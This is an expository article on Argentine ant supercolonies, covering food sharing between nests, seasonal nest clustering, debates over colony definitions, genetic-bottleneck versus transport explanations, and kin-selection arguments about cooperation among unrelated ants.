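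The 50-metre limit may exist because the ants keep to a fixed group of nests, or because the food becomes too diluted to detect farther away. To find out which, the researchers put out dyed bait in three plots in December. In March they returned to the same plots with a different colour and placed the bait at the farthest nest that had contained dyed ants in December. The pattern of dyed nests should have moved with the bait if dilution alone set the limit, but stayed mostly the same if the ants kept to a fixed group.

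In March, 71% of the same nests had dyed ants. The researchers also used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a nest had dyed ants in March, based on its distance from the bait and whether it had dyed ants in December. The coefficient for the December result was 1.84. Since e<sup>1.84</sup> is about 6.3, a nest that had dyed ants in December had roughly six times the odds of having them in March as a nest at the same distance that had none in December.

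This suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence for fixed boundaries is fairly weak. It comes from three plots over three months, during the part of the year when food travelled the shortest distances. The new bait was also at the edge of the old range, so many of the same nests could still reach it.

Other researchers have found similar distances. In earlier tracing studies in orchards and cities, the maximum distance food travelled ranged from 34 to 61 metres. Those studies often found many marked ants at the edge of the search area, so the true range may have been larger. In Markin (1968), for example, many ants carrying a radioactive tracer reached the 40-metre limit of the search within three days. Eradication attempts in Hawaii and southern California provide indirect evidence that food is shared locally, since the poison affected only nearby nests. Buczkowski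 (2012) likewise describes the flow of resources within large supercolonies as discontinuous.

Ellis and colleagues point out that ants can move food between nests without cooperating. Some steal it from other colonies, and others give it up to appease stronger ants. At Jasper Ridge, regular trails and a lack of fighting make sharing the more likely explanation. But nobody has shown that the distance limit there is the same in every habitat.

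### How the groups change with the seasons

The distance over which nests share food changes during the year. These were the average greatest distances in the dye trials:

| Month | Farthest nest with dyed ants |
|---|---|
| December | 12.5 m |
| March | 18.7 m |
| May | 25.7 m |
| July | 31.8 m |

Heller, Sanders and Gordon, in *Linking temporal and spatial scales in the study of an Argentine ant* (2006), compare the yearly cycle to an accordion. Each local group gathers for the winter in one or more large nests, often where it spent the previous winter. By summer, the group has spread into many small nests joined by trails. Trails seldom run directly between nests more than 10 metres apart, so more distant nests usually connect through others in between. These connected groups have a radius of about 10 to 100 metres.

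Gathering may keep the ants warmer in winter, while spreading out may let them reach more food in summer, when the growing brood needs protein. Researchers have observed similar cycles in New Orleans and southern France.

Nests are poor units for counting who cooperates with whom. The ants at Jasper Ridge move to a new nest site every three months on average, and ants that occupy several nests in July may share one in December. When nests merge, their ants live together and raise brood in the same place, as well as sharing food.

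Genetic studies suggest that ants move little between nests over longer periods. At Jasper Ridge, nests about 100 metres apart differ genetically, which suggests that queens usually travel less than that. Ants from different nests also mix less where the species has lived longer. Heller, Sanders and Gordon suggest that workers and queens move less between nests when the ants are densely packed.

### One colony or a mosaic of colonies?

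Researchers disagree about whether these local groups or the whole population should count as a colony. When Giraud and colleagues called the main European supercolony "the largest cooperative unit ever recorded", their behavioural evidence was aggression and inspection tests. Heller and colleagues object that a lack of aggression does not show that nests are connected. They propose calling each group of nests that shares food and workers a colony, and suggest "metacolony" as a better word for the whole population.

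They estimate that such a colony covers up to about 650 square metres and may contain as many as 5 million ants. The 5 million figure looks too high, because even at 3,000 ants per square metre, the highest density they give, 650 square metres would hold just under 2 million.

Their main argument is that the local group determines what the ants can do together. Ants reached a newly discovered bait on only one or two trails from nearby nests, which were connected by trails to other nests. The number of ants that can defend food or fight a native species therefore depends on how many live within reach. Ants a kilometre away don't add to that number, even if they would be peaceful when brought over.

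Moffett answers that one would expect local traffic within any colony that has many nests. Workers use the closest nest, so less food reaches the more distant ones. He notes that Heller and colleagues write that ants "tend to share" within a group, which allows for some exchange between groups. He also asks how the groups could stay separate when their ants are not hostile to one another. The ants might leave the ground between groups empty, or never cross a certain line, but nobody has shown either.

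Soil moisture could explain the grouping without any social boundary. According to Moffett, it varies at Jasper Ridge over tens of metres, the same scale as the groups of nests. Ants that avoid waterlogged ground would live in patches even if they were willing to mix with ants from other patches. Near San Diego, dry ground often confines the ants to stream banks and watered lawns. Moffett also argues that the genetic differences at Jasper Ridge are too small to mark separate colonies, because they are no greater than those within a single small supercolony in Argentina.

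Each side can explain things that the other's definition leaves out. Moffett's view explains why ants carried in cargo can join a distant population, why groups that have lost contact can mix again peacefully, and why lethal fighting occurs only at the borders between supercolonies. Gordon and Heller's view explains why the number of ants at a food source depends on local nests and why poison works only near where it is placed. It also helps explain why the edge of the invaded area at Jasper Ridge moves with the seasons. Surveys there found the ants in more places in September, when nests were spread out, than in May.

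Researchers don't yet know whether the local groups are lasting social units or temporary results of distance and terrain. Moffett suggests putting food between two groups to see whether the ants build trails that connect them, or moving workers from one group to another to see whether they settle there. The dye experiment shows some stability over three months, which is too short to answer the question.

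Definitions also vary in how they treat geographic separation. *Quantification of supercolonial traits in the yellow crazy ant, Anoplolepis gracilipes* counts every geographically separate population as its own supercolony, even if ants from different populations would not fight. Under this rule, Argentine ants in California and Europe would belong to separate supercolonies, although they meet peacefully. Jes Pedersen, one of the biologists behind the European study, welcomed Moffett's review in a 2012 commentary, *The logic of hypersocial colonies*, and acknowledged that differing and changing views, including his own, had caused misunderstandings in the field. Gordon and Heller (2012) also published a comment, *Seeing the forest and the trees*, in the same journal.

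Under any of these definitions, the ants have no known way of coordinating work across a supercolony. Workers respond to the ants, trails and food around them, and none of the tracing studies found a centre that directed them. If ants passed something from nest to nest along the European coast without interruption, at the 40 metres every three days in Markin's study, it would take more than 1,200 years to travel 6,004 kilometres. An alarm might spread faster than food, but it would still need an unbroken chain of ants, which the main supercolony lacks because it lives in separate patches. Its nests in Italy and Spain can follow the same rules and accept each other's ants, but they cannot plan or act together.

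## Did a loss of genetic diversity produce the supercolonies?

Argentine ants lost some genetic diversity when people carried them overseas, but this loss probably did not create their supercolonies, because the ants also live in supercolonies in their native South America. Biologists have proposed three main explanations for the overseas supercolonies: a bottleneck left the ants too alike to tell colonies apart, natural selection acted against rare colony odours, or people transported ants from supercolonies that already existed. The evidence now favours transport, although selection may have contributed.

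### The bottleneck explanation

Biologists usually expect a bottleneck to harm an invading species, because inbreeding may weaken the population and natural selection has less variation to act on. Social animals might be an exception. According to *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance*, a study of an invasive ant, the descendants of a few founders might cooperate more because they are genetically alike. But the study found that the ant was more abundant where its genetic diversity was higher.

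*Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations* (Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues, 1999) compared the genetic diversity, behaviour and ecology of native and introduced Argentine ants to examine whether the species owes its success overseas to a lack of fighting among its members. *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species* (Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues, 2000) attributed the lack of fighting to a genetic bottleneck.

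Their explanation starts from the fact that ants inherit much of their colony odour. Colonies with different alleles of the genes that affect odour should smell different, but a small group of founders carries only some of these alleles. Their descendants therefore smell more alike than ants in the native range, and accept ants they would otherwise have attacked. If the founders carried only one allele of each gene, all their descendants would inherit the same odour and belong to one colony.

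The evidence came from genetic markers and staged fights. Science News' *Invader ants win by losing diversity* reports that ants from neighbouring colonies fought more readily in Argentina than in the United States. Nests that differed more genetically were also more likely to fight. Buczkowski, Vargo and Silverman (2004), in *The diminutive supercolony*, summarise the finding that nests sharing 60% or fewer of their alleles showed moderate to high aggression, while nests sharing more than 75% showed none.

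Researchers usually measure a loss of diversity using allelic richness and expected heterozygosity. Allelic richness is the number of alleles per marker, adjusted for sample size. Expected heterozygosity is the probability that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population are different alleles. It equals 1 − Σp<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the frequency of allele i. Two equally common alleles give a value of 0.5, while alleles with frequencies of 90% and 10% give 0.18.

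The team behind *The worldwide expansion of the Argentine ant* later measured both in its 25 native and 14 introduced supercolonies, using five highly variable microsatellites:

| Average per supercolony | Native | Introduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelic richness | 4.83 | 3.23 | −33% |
| Expected heterozygosity | 0.719 | 0.527 | −27% |

So the introduced ants are less diverse on average, as the bottleneck explanation requires. But 10 of the 14 introduced supercolonies had more alleles than the least diverse native supercolony.

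These figures concern neutral markers, and nobody has measured how much variation the ants lost at the genes for colony odour. Neutral markers are still useful here because a bottleneck affects the whole genome. Chance determines which alleles the founders carry, whatever those alleles do. If a bottleneck removed nearly all the variation in colony odour, it should also have removed a great deal of variation elsewhere.

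### How many queens founded the European population?

Giraud and colleagues tested this prediction in Europe. They compared 60 workers from a native population in Argentina with 60 from each of the two European supercolonies, the main and the Catalonian. At 17 microsatellites, the European ants had 28% fewer alleles, an average loss of 1.4 alleles per marker.

The researchers then estimated how many founders could have carried the remaining alleles. In 2,000 simulated introductions, they drew queens at random from the Argentine population and counted the alleles lost. Each queen counted as three sets of genes: two of her own and one in the sperm she carried from a single male, because male ants have only one set. To match the observed loss, the founders had to include at least 6 to 13 unrelated queens, or 18 to 39 sets of genes. The true number may have been higher, because the simulation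 assumed that the ants lost no more alleles after they arrived.

A bottleneck of this size would mostly remove rare alleles. The chance that 18 randomly drawn sets of genes all lack an allele with a frequency of 10% is 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%. For an allele with a frequency of 20%, the chance is less than 2%. If the source population had several common alleles for colony odour, the founders would almost certainly have brought more than one of them to Europe.

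The estimate depends on how well one Argentine population represents the true source. If the source had fewer alleles than that population, the introduced ants lost even less diversity and there were more founders than estimated. If it had more alleles, the bottleneck was more severe than estimated.

The aggression tests were also evidence against a simple bottleneck. Genetic distance did not predict fighting within the main European supercolony, although in the American study, nests that shared fewer alleles fought more. The deadly fights between the two supercolonies showed that the European ants could still recognise outsiders.

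### Selection against rare labels

Giraud and colleagues proposed instead that natural selection had removed the variation in colony odour after the ants arrived, a process they called "genetic cleansing". The ants had left behind many of their parasites and competitors, so their nests became crowded. Ants from different colonies met more often, and territories became harder to defend. A colony with a common odour would recognise more of its neighbours as members and fight less. Laboratory colonies that do not fight their neighbours grow larger, so such a colony should produce more offspring. Rare odours would disappear, while neutral genetic markers, which have no effect on fighting, would keep most of their variation.

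The biologist Ross Crozier described the underlying problem, now called Crozier's paradox, in 1986. Precise recognition requires variation in the labels, as Tsutsui explains in a 2004 review, because ants couldn't tell colonies apart if they all smelled the same. But when animals attack those with unfamiliar labels, the ones with rare labels suffer most, so recognition tends to destroy the variation it depends on.

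Suppose, for example, that 60% of colonies have label A and 40% have label B, and that each colony meets one other colony at random. A colony's fitness, or relative contribution to the next generation, is 1 if the other colony has the same label and 0.9 if it doesn't.

- A colony with label A meets a stranger 40% of the time, so its average fitness is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96.
- A colony with label B meets a stranger 60% of the time, so its average fitness is 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94.
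- The average fitness of all colonies is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.952.
- The share of label A in the next generation is 0.6 × 0.96 / 0.952, or about 60.5%.

Half a percentage point is a small change, but the advantage of label A grows as it spreads, because colonies with label B meet more and more strangers. After about 60 generations, more than 99% of colonies have label A. More generally, if the two labels have shares p and q and a meeting with a stranger costs c, the share p changes in one generation by

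Δp = c p q (p − q) / (1 − 2 c p q)

The change is zero when the labels are equally common, but any small imbalance grows. Label A wins only because it was more common at the start. A new label has almost no chance of spreading, because if 1% of colonies have it, their fitness is 0.901, compared with 0.999 for the others.

Whether selection preserves or removes variety depends on whether a match leads to rejection or acceptance. Many plants reject pollen that carries their own type, which prevents them from fertilising themselves. More plants therefore accept pollen of a rare type than pollen of a common one, so selection preserves variety. Ants accept other ants that match them, so selection removes variety unless something else maintains it.

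The example leaves out the benefits of rejecting strangers, such as keeping out thieves and parasites. It also assumes that colonies meet at random, whereas real colonies mostly meet their neighbours, so different labels could become most common in different places. Giraud and colleagues suggested that the two European supercolonies had ended up with different recognition alleles.

The European ants' tolerance of genetically different members is only indirect evidence for the cleansing proposal. The researchers did not identify the recognition genes or show that those genes had been more diverse when the ants arrived in Europe. The ants would show the same tolerance if each supercolony had arrived with a single label.

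Tsutsui, Suarez and Grosberg (2003), in *Genetic diversity, asymmetrical aggression, and recognition in a widespread invasive species*, studied another way selection might reduce diversity. They found that in attacks between colonies, one side could be more aggressive than the other. According to Buczkowski and colleagues, they concluded that strong selection against genetically diverse colonies established and maintains the large Californian supercolony.

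The way ants learn their colony's odour might explain such an asymmetry. Workers that grow up among varied odours may learn to accept a wide range of them, while workers from a more uniform colony accept only a narrow range. Workers from the uniform colony would then attack ants that do not at first treat them as enemies. The disadvantage here is variety within a colony, whereas in Crozier's paradox it is a rare label, but both disadvantages would make the surviving ants more alike.

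Asymmetrical attacks could therefore help a supercolony expand and remain uniform. They don't show that the ants lived in small family colonies before they left South America, which was an assumption of both the bottleneck and cleansing explanations.

### Supercolonies in the native range

Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) questioned that assumption in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*. They studied 158 nests in ten populations, four in the native range and six introduced. Two of the introduced populations were in parts of Argentina where the species is not native. The researchers sorted the nests into breeding groups with a statistical method that used only genetic markers, not the nests' locations or whether their ants fought.

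Three of the four native populations contained several breeding groups. One, along a six-kilometre road at Otamendi, north of Buenos Aires, contained 19. When the researchers tested pairs of nests, ants from the same group fought in none of 14 pairs, while ants from different groups fought in more than 71% of 21 pairs. Each group was a supercolony with many queens, and its workers were no more closely related to their nestmates than to ants in the supercolony's other nests. These supercolonies were 25 to 500 metres across, much smaller than the introduced ones. In one place, nests of different supercolonies were 13 metres apart.

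This suggests that earlier comparisons between native and introduced ants were misleading. Two nests a kilometre apart in Argentina usually belong to different supercolonies, so their ants fight and differ genetically, while two nests that far apart in California usually belong to the same one. Researchers who sample both places in the same way without accounting for this are comparing differences between supercolonies in Argentina with differences within a supercolony in California. The ants then seem to have changed their social organisation when they were introduced, even if only the size of the supercolonies changed.

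Pedersen and colleagues concluded that there was "currently no empirical support" for the idea that lost diversity at the recognition genes played a key role. That included the proposal by Giraud and two other researchers, even though all three co-wrote the paper with Pedersen.

Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues returned to Otamendi for *Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range* (2009). Along three kilometres of the same road, they sampled a strip of vegetation about two metres wide between the road and a canal. They collected ants about every 50 metres and tested ants from neighbouring nests against each other. Where the ants fought, the researchers searched between the two nests for the exact border.

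They found 11 supercolonies, between 1 and 515 metres long, with an average length of 145 metres. The genetic analysis sorted the nests into the same 11 groups in nine of ten runs. The tenth run was less certain but still gave 11 groups as the most likely number. Ants within a supercolony differed little, while those from different supercolonies were hostile and genetically distinct:

| Comparison | Average aggression score (0 to 5) | Differentiation (F<sub>ST</sub>) |
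|---|---|---|
| Nests of the same supercolony | 1.10 | 0.006 |
| Different supercolonies | 3.02 | 0.203 |

Among pairs of ants from different supercolonies, those that differed more at neutral genetic markers were not more aggressive. Chemical distance did not predict aggression either, but the team could measure it in only six supercolonies and could have missed a moderate effect. Vogel and colleagues argue that several earlier studies found a link because they mixed pairs from the same supercolony with pairs from different ones. Mixing them produces a correlation between genetic distance and aggression even if aggression depends only on whether the ants belong to the same supercolony.

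Seven of the 11 native supercolonies also showed signs of a recent bottleneck. A bottleneck removes rare alleles first, and these contribute little to heterozygosity, so for a while heterozygosity is higher than expected from the number of alleles left. The test detects this excess. Native supercolonies evidently also begin with small numbers of queens, so bottlenecks are not limited to ants that people carry overseas. A bottleneck may even help give each new native supercolony a uniform label, although the study did not test this.

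Of the 12 supercolonies that occupied the three-kilometre stretch at Otamendi in 1999, only one was still there in 2005, a loss of about 34% a year if the rate was constant. The researchers considered whether the old supercolonies had survived but changed genetically beyond recognition. They calculated that supercolonies with 100 or more queens each should have shown almost no genetic change in six years.

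New supercolonies were no more similar to their neighbours than to distant supercolonies, so they had probably come from elsewhere, perhaps on floating debris or with human help. Floods, fire ants, disease and rival supercolonies may all destroy established colonies, but the study did not determine which matters most.

This short life may partly explain the difference in size. Native supercolonies can expand by several tens of metres a year. At 50 metres a year, a supercolony would spread 150 metres in three years and five kilometres in a century. This rough calculation suggests that overseas supercolonies could become much larger by surviving longer, without any change in behaviour. They would still need human transport to spread over hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

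### Shipping ready-made supercolonies

If Argentine ants already live in supercolonies in South America, a cargo ship can carry part of one to another continent. The queens and workers arrive with a shared label and their descendants keep it, so their social organisation doesn't have to change after they land.

The worldwide comparison of supercolonies, which found at least seven separate introductions from the native range, supports this explanation. The researchers grouped introduced supercolonies by mitochondrial type and used microsatellites to tell apart separate introductions of the same type. They assumed that the types already existed in South America, because new ones were unlikely to arise and spread in the hundred years or so since most of the introductions. The seven groups are these:

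| Introduced supercolonies with a probable common origin | Reason for grouping or separating them |
|---|---|
| California, Hawaii, main European supercolony, Australia, New Zealand, western Japan (Hiroshima) | Same mitochondrial type and fairly similar microsatellites |
| South Africa | Same mitochondrial type as the group above but very different microsatellites |
| Chile, Ecuador, Bermuda | Another shared mitochondrial type |
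| Catalonia | A type found in no other introduced supercolony |
| Kobe, Japan | A type found in no other introduced supercolony |
| Tucumán, Argentina | A type found in no other introduced supercolony |
| La Rioja, Argentina | A type found in no other introduced supercolony |

Some of these populations probably came from other introduced ones. About 86% of the alleles in the Hawaiian ants also occurred in California, and 84% of those in the New Zealand ants also occurred in Australia. In both cases, people recorded the ants at the probable source before they recorded them at the destination. The total of seven is a minimum, because the researchers did not sample every known supercolony. The Chilean ants may also have arrived independently of those in Ecuador and Bermuda.

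Among the introduced supercolonies, only the Californian one had more than one mitochondrial type, and there only one of 20 ants differed. By contrast, the researchers found more than one type at each native site where they had sampled several supercolonies. They therefore infer that each introduced supercolony came from a single source rather than a merger of several.

This inference is weaker for the group that includes California and the main European supercolony. Its mitochondrial type occurred in 10 of the 25 native supercolonies, so founders from two of them could have arrived together and still had the same type. But it is unlikely that they merged, because supercolonies don't seem to mix. Jaquiery et al. (2005) examined 332 ants from a zone where the two European supercolonies meet and found none of mixed ancestry, even though some of their nests were less than 30 metres apart.

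Mothapo and Wossler likewise interpret the two hostile groups in South Africa's Western Cape as the result of more than one colonisation.

A common origin also explains why ants from California, Europe and Japan accept one another. If a bottleneck or selection had made the ants uniform separately on each continent, they would have had to end up with the same label every time. That could happen if the label was common in every founding group, but a simpler explanation is that all these ants inherited it from one supercolony. The genetic evidence does not rule out selection before that supercolony spread around the world.

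Transport doesn't explain how supercolonies evolved in South America, where bottlenecks and selection against rare labels may both have contributed. It also doesn't explain on its own why the introduced supercolonies became so large. Vogel and colleagues attribute their growth mainly to traits the ants already had, combined with escape from predators, parasites and competitors.

### Small supercolonies in the southeastern United States

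Argentine ants reached the southeastern United States before California but have not formed such large supercolonies there. Buczkowski and colleagues compared the two regions by collecting ants at 16 sites in each, along routes about 700 kilometres long. The southeastern sites were in North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia. They examined 15 workers from each site at seven microsatellites and placed single workers into laboratory colonies from other sites, testing every possible pair of sites within each region.

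| Measure | Southeast | California |
|---|---|---|
| Alleles found | 47 | 23 |
| Expected heterozygosity | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Alleles shared by two sites, on average | 57% | 75% |
| Differentiation between sites (F<sub>ST</sub>) | 0.126 | 0.194 |
| Encounters that led to fighting | 85.8% | 0% |

All 23 alleles found in the Californian ants also occurred in the Southeast. Buczkowski and colleagues therefore suggest that the Californian ants came from there and passed through two bottlenecks, a minor one on entering the United States and a severe one on the way west. They see the difference between the regions as support for the bottleneck explanation, because the Californian ants are both less genetically diverse and more peaceful.

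But the comparison has the same weakness as the early comparisons with Argentina. None of the Californian ants fought, so all 16 sites probably belonged to one supercolony, while the southeastern sites belonged to many. A sample from many supercolonies should contain more alleles than a sample of the same size from one, even if no single southeastern supercolony is more diverse than the Californian one.

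The results within each region do not fit the bottleneck explanation well either. Ants from some Californian sites that shared only about half their alleles did not fight, while ants from some southeastern sites that shared 70% almost always did. The peaceful Californian sites were also at least as genetically differentiated from one another as the hostile southeastern ones. Buczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that they found no threshold of genetic similarity below which the ants became aggressive, perhaps because neutral markers are poor indicators of differences in the genes for colony odour.

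Separate introductions would explain the fighting more simply. Buczkowski and colleagues themselves suggest that ships brought ants to the Southeast several times during decades of trade with South America. If those ants came from different native supercolonies, they would have arrived with different labels and had no reason to stop fighting.

Climate and competition may have kept these colonies small. Most occupied less than 2,500 square metres in towns and cities. The average January low was −1 °C at the southeastern sites and 4 °C at the Californian ones. The red imported fire ant has also displaced Argentine ants in parts of the Southeast. To separate the two influences, Buczkowski and colleagues proposed studying Argentine ants around New Orleans, where winters are milder but fire ants are also present.

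The evidence from the Southeast does not rule out selection against rare labels, because the small, scattered colonies there seldom meet and a rare label does them little harm. It also shows that introduction overseas is not enough to produce a huge supercolony, even after a century.

### Invasion without supercolonies

*Brachymyrmex patagonicus*, a tiny ant that is also invasive, reaches high densities while keeping boundaries between its colonies. *Divide and conquer*, a study of introduced populations, reports that neighbouring colonies differ clearly in genes and odour and that their workers recognise outsiders.

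This is a problem for any claim that crowding alone leads to supercolonies. If frequent meetings between colonies made rare labels too harmful to keep, dense populations of this ant should be losing the borders between colonies. They may not have had enough time. Fights between colonies may also harm them less than they harm Argentine ants, or they may benefit more from excluding outsiders.

The case is less informative about bottlenecks. According to the study, the ants may have kept enough diversity to recognise outsiders, perhaps because people introduced them several times from different places. Such a small ant is easy to transport unnoticed. But nobody has measured the species' genetic diversity in its native range, so researchers don't know how much the introduced ants lost, if any.

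For now, *Brachymyrmex patagonicus* mainly shows that an ant can be invasive and abundant without forming supercolonies. Argentine ants had supercolonies before they spread, which may be why the two species live so differently overseas even though they come from the same continent.

### A shared label, not a shared genome

The bottleneck explanation became popular in a form simpler than the evidence. In a 2000 UC San Diego press release, Tsutsui says that ants recognise colony members "based on how genetically similar they are to themselves". UC Davis' *Ant pests are all one happy family* describes the Californian ants as a close-knit sisterhood. Readers could easily conclude that the ants had become nearly identical and could no longer recognise strangers.

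But Argentine ants overseas still attack members of rival supercolonies, which shows that they can recognize outsiders. They ignore other members of their own supercolony because those ants carry an acceptable label.

The six related supercolonies in California, Hawaii, Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Japan also still differ genetically, with F<sub>ST</sub> between them ranging from about 0.1 to nearly 0.4. The average between hostile neighbours at Otamendi is about 0.2. The two studies used different sets of markers, and F<sub>ST</sub> tends to be higher when populations have lost diversity, so the values are not strictly comparable. But they show that ants can differ considerably across the genome and still accept each other, while ants with smaller differences may fight.

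More recent papers, including the diet study by van Wilgenburg and colleagues, still describe the workers of a supercolony as genetically similar. This is correct if it means they are usually more alike than ants from different supercolonies. Their similarity doesn't mean that a worker measures its overall kinship with every ant it meets, since the odour it responds to depends on only some of the other ant's genes.

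The distinction matters for attempts to control the ants. Genome Biology (2000) used the bottleneck explanation to suggest that adding new alleles to the introduced populations might make the ants fight one another again and give native species a chance. This could work only if the newcomers bred with the residents. Queens and workers from another supercolony would carry a foreign label, so the residents would attack them. Even if the newcomers survived, their genes would probably stay separate, as they have in Europe's two supercolonies, creating a second invasive supercolony beside the first.

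## Why does natural selection not end help among unrelated ants?

Argentine ant workers raise brood that are, on average, no more closely related to them than other ants in the supercolony are. Evolutionary theory predicts that such help should eventually break down, and it may still do so in the largest supercolonies. In South America, where the behaviour evolved, supercolonies are small and compete with one another. Members of a supercolony there are more closely related to each other than to their rivals, so natural selection may still favour help.

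### Hamilton's rule

A worker that doesn't breed cannot pass on its genes directly. But its relatives carry copies of many of them, so a gene that makes workers help can spread if the help gives those relatives enough extra offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the condition in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours help if

r b > c

Here r is the helper's relatedness to those it helps, b is the number of extra offspring they gain, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Biologists call this process kin selection.

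In a colony whose only queen mated with one male, the workers and the young queens they raise are full sisters. Their relatedness is 0.75, because their father has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. A gene for helping can spread if the sisters gain more than 1.33 offspring for each one the worker gives up. The benefit is multiplied by relatedness, so if relatedness is zero, kin selection cannot favour any help that reduces the helper's own reproduction, however large the benefit.

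An Argentine ant nest has many queens, and ants from different nests mix, so a worker mostly raises the offspring of queens that are not its mother. Giraud and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the origin of this kind of society had been a mystery for more than 30 years.

### Related compared with whom?

Relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. It can be calculated as

r = (Q − P) / (1 − P)

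Q is the genetic identity of two nestmates, meaning how alike their genes are on a scale where an ant compared with itself scores 1. P is the average genetic identity of two ants drawn at random from the reference population. Relatedness is zero if nestmates are only as alike as the average random pair, and negative if they are less alike.

Suppose that two nestmates have an identity of 0.60. Because nests of a supercolony hardly differ, two ants from different nests of the same supercolony also have an identity of 0.60. Two ants drawn from all the supercolonies of the region have an identity of only 0.30. The same nestmates then have two different values of relatedness:

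| Reference population | Q | P | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own supercolony | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All supercolonies of the region | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Whether a worker's help makes her genes more common depends on which ants compete with those she helps. Suppose her care allows ten more young ants to survive in a place that is already full, so that ten others die. If the ten that die belong to the same supercolony, they are as likely to carry her genes as the ten that survive, so her genes become no more common. If they belong to a rival supercolony, they are less likely to carry her genes, so her genes become more common in the region.

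Vogel and colleagues therefore argue that the reference population should include all the ants that may eventually compete. In the example, relatedness is 0 when nests of one supercolony compete with each other, so costly help cannot spread. When supercolonies compete, relatedness is 0.43, and help can spread if its benefit is more than about 2.3 times its cost.

The longer a supercolony is, the smaller the share of its ants that compete with outsiders. The native supercolonies at Otamendi, in Argentina, averaged 145 metres long. If ants compete mainly with others within 50 metres, about two thirds of the ants in a strip of that length live close enough to an end to compete with outsiders. In a strip 100 kilometres long, only 0.1% do. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because neighbouring supercolonies at Otamendi were 11 to 356 metres apart.

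### Relatedness in real supercolonies

Pedersen and colleagues found that the relatedness of nestmates in native supercolonies was indistinguishable from zero, just as in introduced ones. Any explanation of why selection does not end help among unrelated ants must therefore also apply to the native supercolonies in South America.

At Otamendi, Vogel and colleagues calculated relatedness both ways, using 530 workers from 53 nests. With their own supercolony as the reference, nestmates had an average relatedness of 0.018, not significantly different from zero. With all 11 supercolonies as the reference, it was 0.304, a little more than the 0.25 between human half-siblings. Ants from different nests of the same supercolony had the same value as nestmates.

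Earlier studies reported fairly high relatedness within native nests. Vogel and colleagues attribute this finding to the pooling of several supercolonies, which had also distorted comparisons of aggression.

A larger reference population isn't always the right one. In *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, Eyer, McDowell and colleagues (2018) studied another South American ant that has invaded the southern United States. In its native range, nestmates had an average relatedness of 0.57. In the United States, where the ants seem to form a single supercolony more than 2,000 kilometres across, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.16 when the researchers used the native and introduced ants together as the reference. They consider that figure irrelevant to selection, because ants in Texas do not compete with ants in Argentina.

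The main European supercolony of the Argentine ant presents the same problem. Ants from the same site are genetically more alike than ants from opposite ends of the range, but ants at opposite ends never compete. Eyer and colleagues conclude that selection for altruism in such a supercolony should occur only at the borders.

### The dead-end argument

Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues argue in *Unicolonial ants* (2009) that unicolonial ants are an evolutionary dead end. In their account, a supercolony begins as a family and keeps growing, but its workers still behave as their ancestors did in small colonies. That behaviour evolved because it helped close relatives. In an enormous colony it no longer does, so selection stops maintaining it.

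One expected result is that worker behaviour slowly gets worse. A mutation that makes workers feed larvae badly tends to die out in a family colony, because the underfed larvae often carry it too. In a large supercolony, the underfed larvae are no more likely to carry it than the well-fed larvae in other nests, so the damage does not make the mutation rarer. Chance alone determines whether it spreads, so mutations that harm worker behaviour can build up over many generations.

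Selfish variants are a more immediate danger. A female larva can become either a queen or a worker. A mutation that makes more of its carriers become queens leaves more descendants, while the resulting loss of workers is spread across the whole supercolony. In ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution*, Jes Pedersen describes the extreme case of a queen that lays only queen-producing eggs. Other queens' workers raise her daughters, which also lay only queen-producing eggs, until too few workers are left to keep the colony going.

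The evidence for an evolutionary dead end comes from the ant family tree, where unicolonial species are scattered at the tips of separate branches. According to *Societies Drifting Apart?*, the closest living relative of a unicolonial species is never unicolonial itself. If supercolonies lasted for millions of years, some of these species should have split in two, leaving pairs or groups of related unicolonial species. Helanterä and colleagues compare the pattern to that of asexual reproduction, which can also succeed in the short term without lasting.

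But this pattern has other possible explanations. ScienceNordic reports that 15 to 20 of 12,643 ant species form supercolonies. If 20 species had acquired the trait recently and at random, the chance that a given one's sister species also had it would be about 0.15%. The lack of sister pairs therefore suggests that the trait is young wherever it occurs, but not that selfishness destroyed the older cases. Some species may have returned to ordinary colonies, and others may have formed large supercolonies only since people began moving them around.

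The pattern may also be less clear than it seemed in 2009. Three of the four species identified in the *Tapinoma nigerrimum* complex, a group of closely related ants, form supercolonies. They may have inherited the trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

The argument also depends on low relatedness, which not all supercolonies have. *Societies Drifting Apart?* reports that workers in yellow crazy ant supercolonies are closely related, so selfish behaviour is less likely to evolve there.

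### Competition between supercolonies

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that competition in the native range keeps selfish mutants in check. A supercolony in which such a mutant spreads should produce fewer workers and lose territory to its neighbours. The mutant would then disappear along with its supercolony.

This can work only if mutants rarely move between supercolonies. Vogel and colleagues estimated how much movement there is from the genetic differences at Otamendi. If each supercolony had 1,000 breeding queens, about 0.066% of the young queens and males would move to another supercolony each generation. That is equivalent to less than one queen per supercolony, and the estimate is about the same for supercolonies with 10 or 100 queens.

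Supercolonies must also differ in how many selfish mutants they contain, and they are more likely to differ when each has few founders. Suppose that 5% of the gene copies in an old supercolony carry a selfish mutation, and that ten of its queens found a new one. Together with the sperm they carry, they bring 30 sets of genes. The chance that none of these contains the mutation is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. About one in five new supercolonies would start without the mutation, while some of the others would start with more than 5%.

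Vogel and colleagues think that competition between supercolonies could balance the spread of harmful traits inside them by removing the supercolonies that have too many. About a third of the supercolonies at Otamendi disappeared each year, which gives selection many opportunities to act.

However, nobody knows whether the ants in the supercolonies that disappeared were more selfish or less capable than the ants in those that replaced them. Floods may have destroyed many of the lost supercolonies regardless of how selfish or capable their ants were. High turnover removes selfish mutants only if supercolonies that carry them die more often or start fewer new ones.

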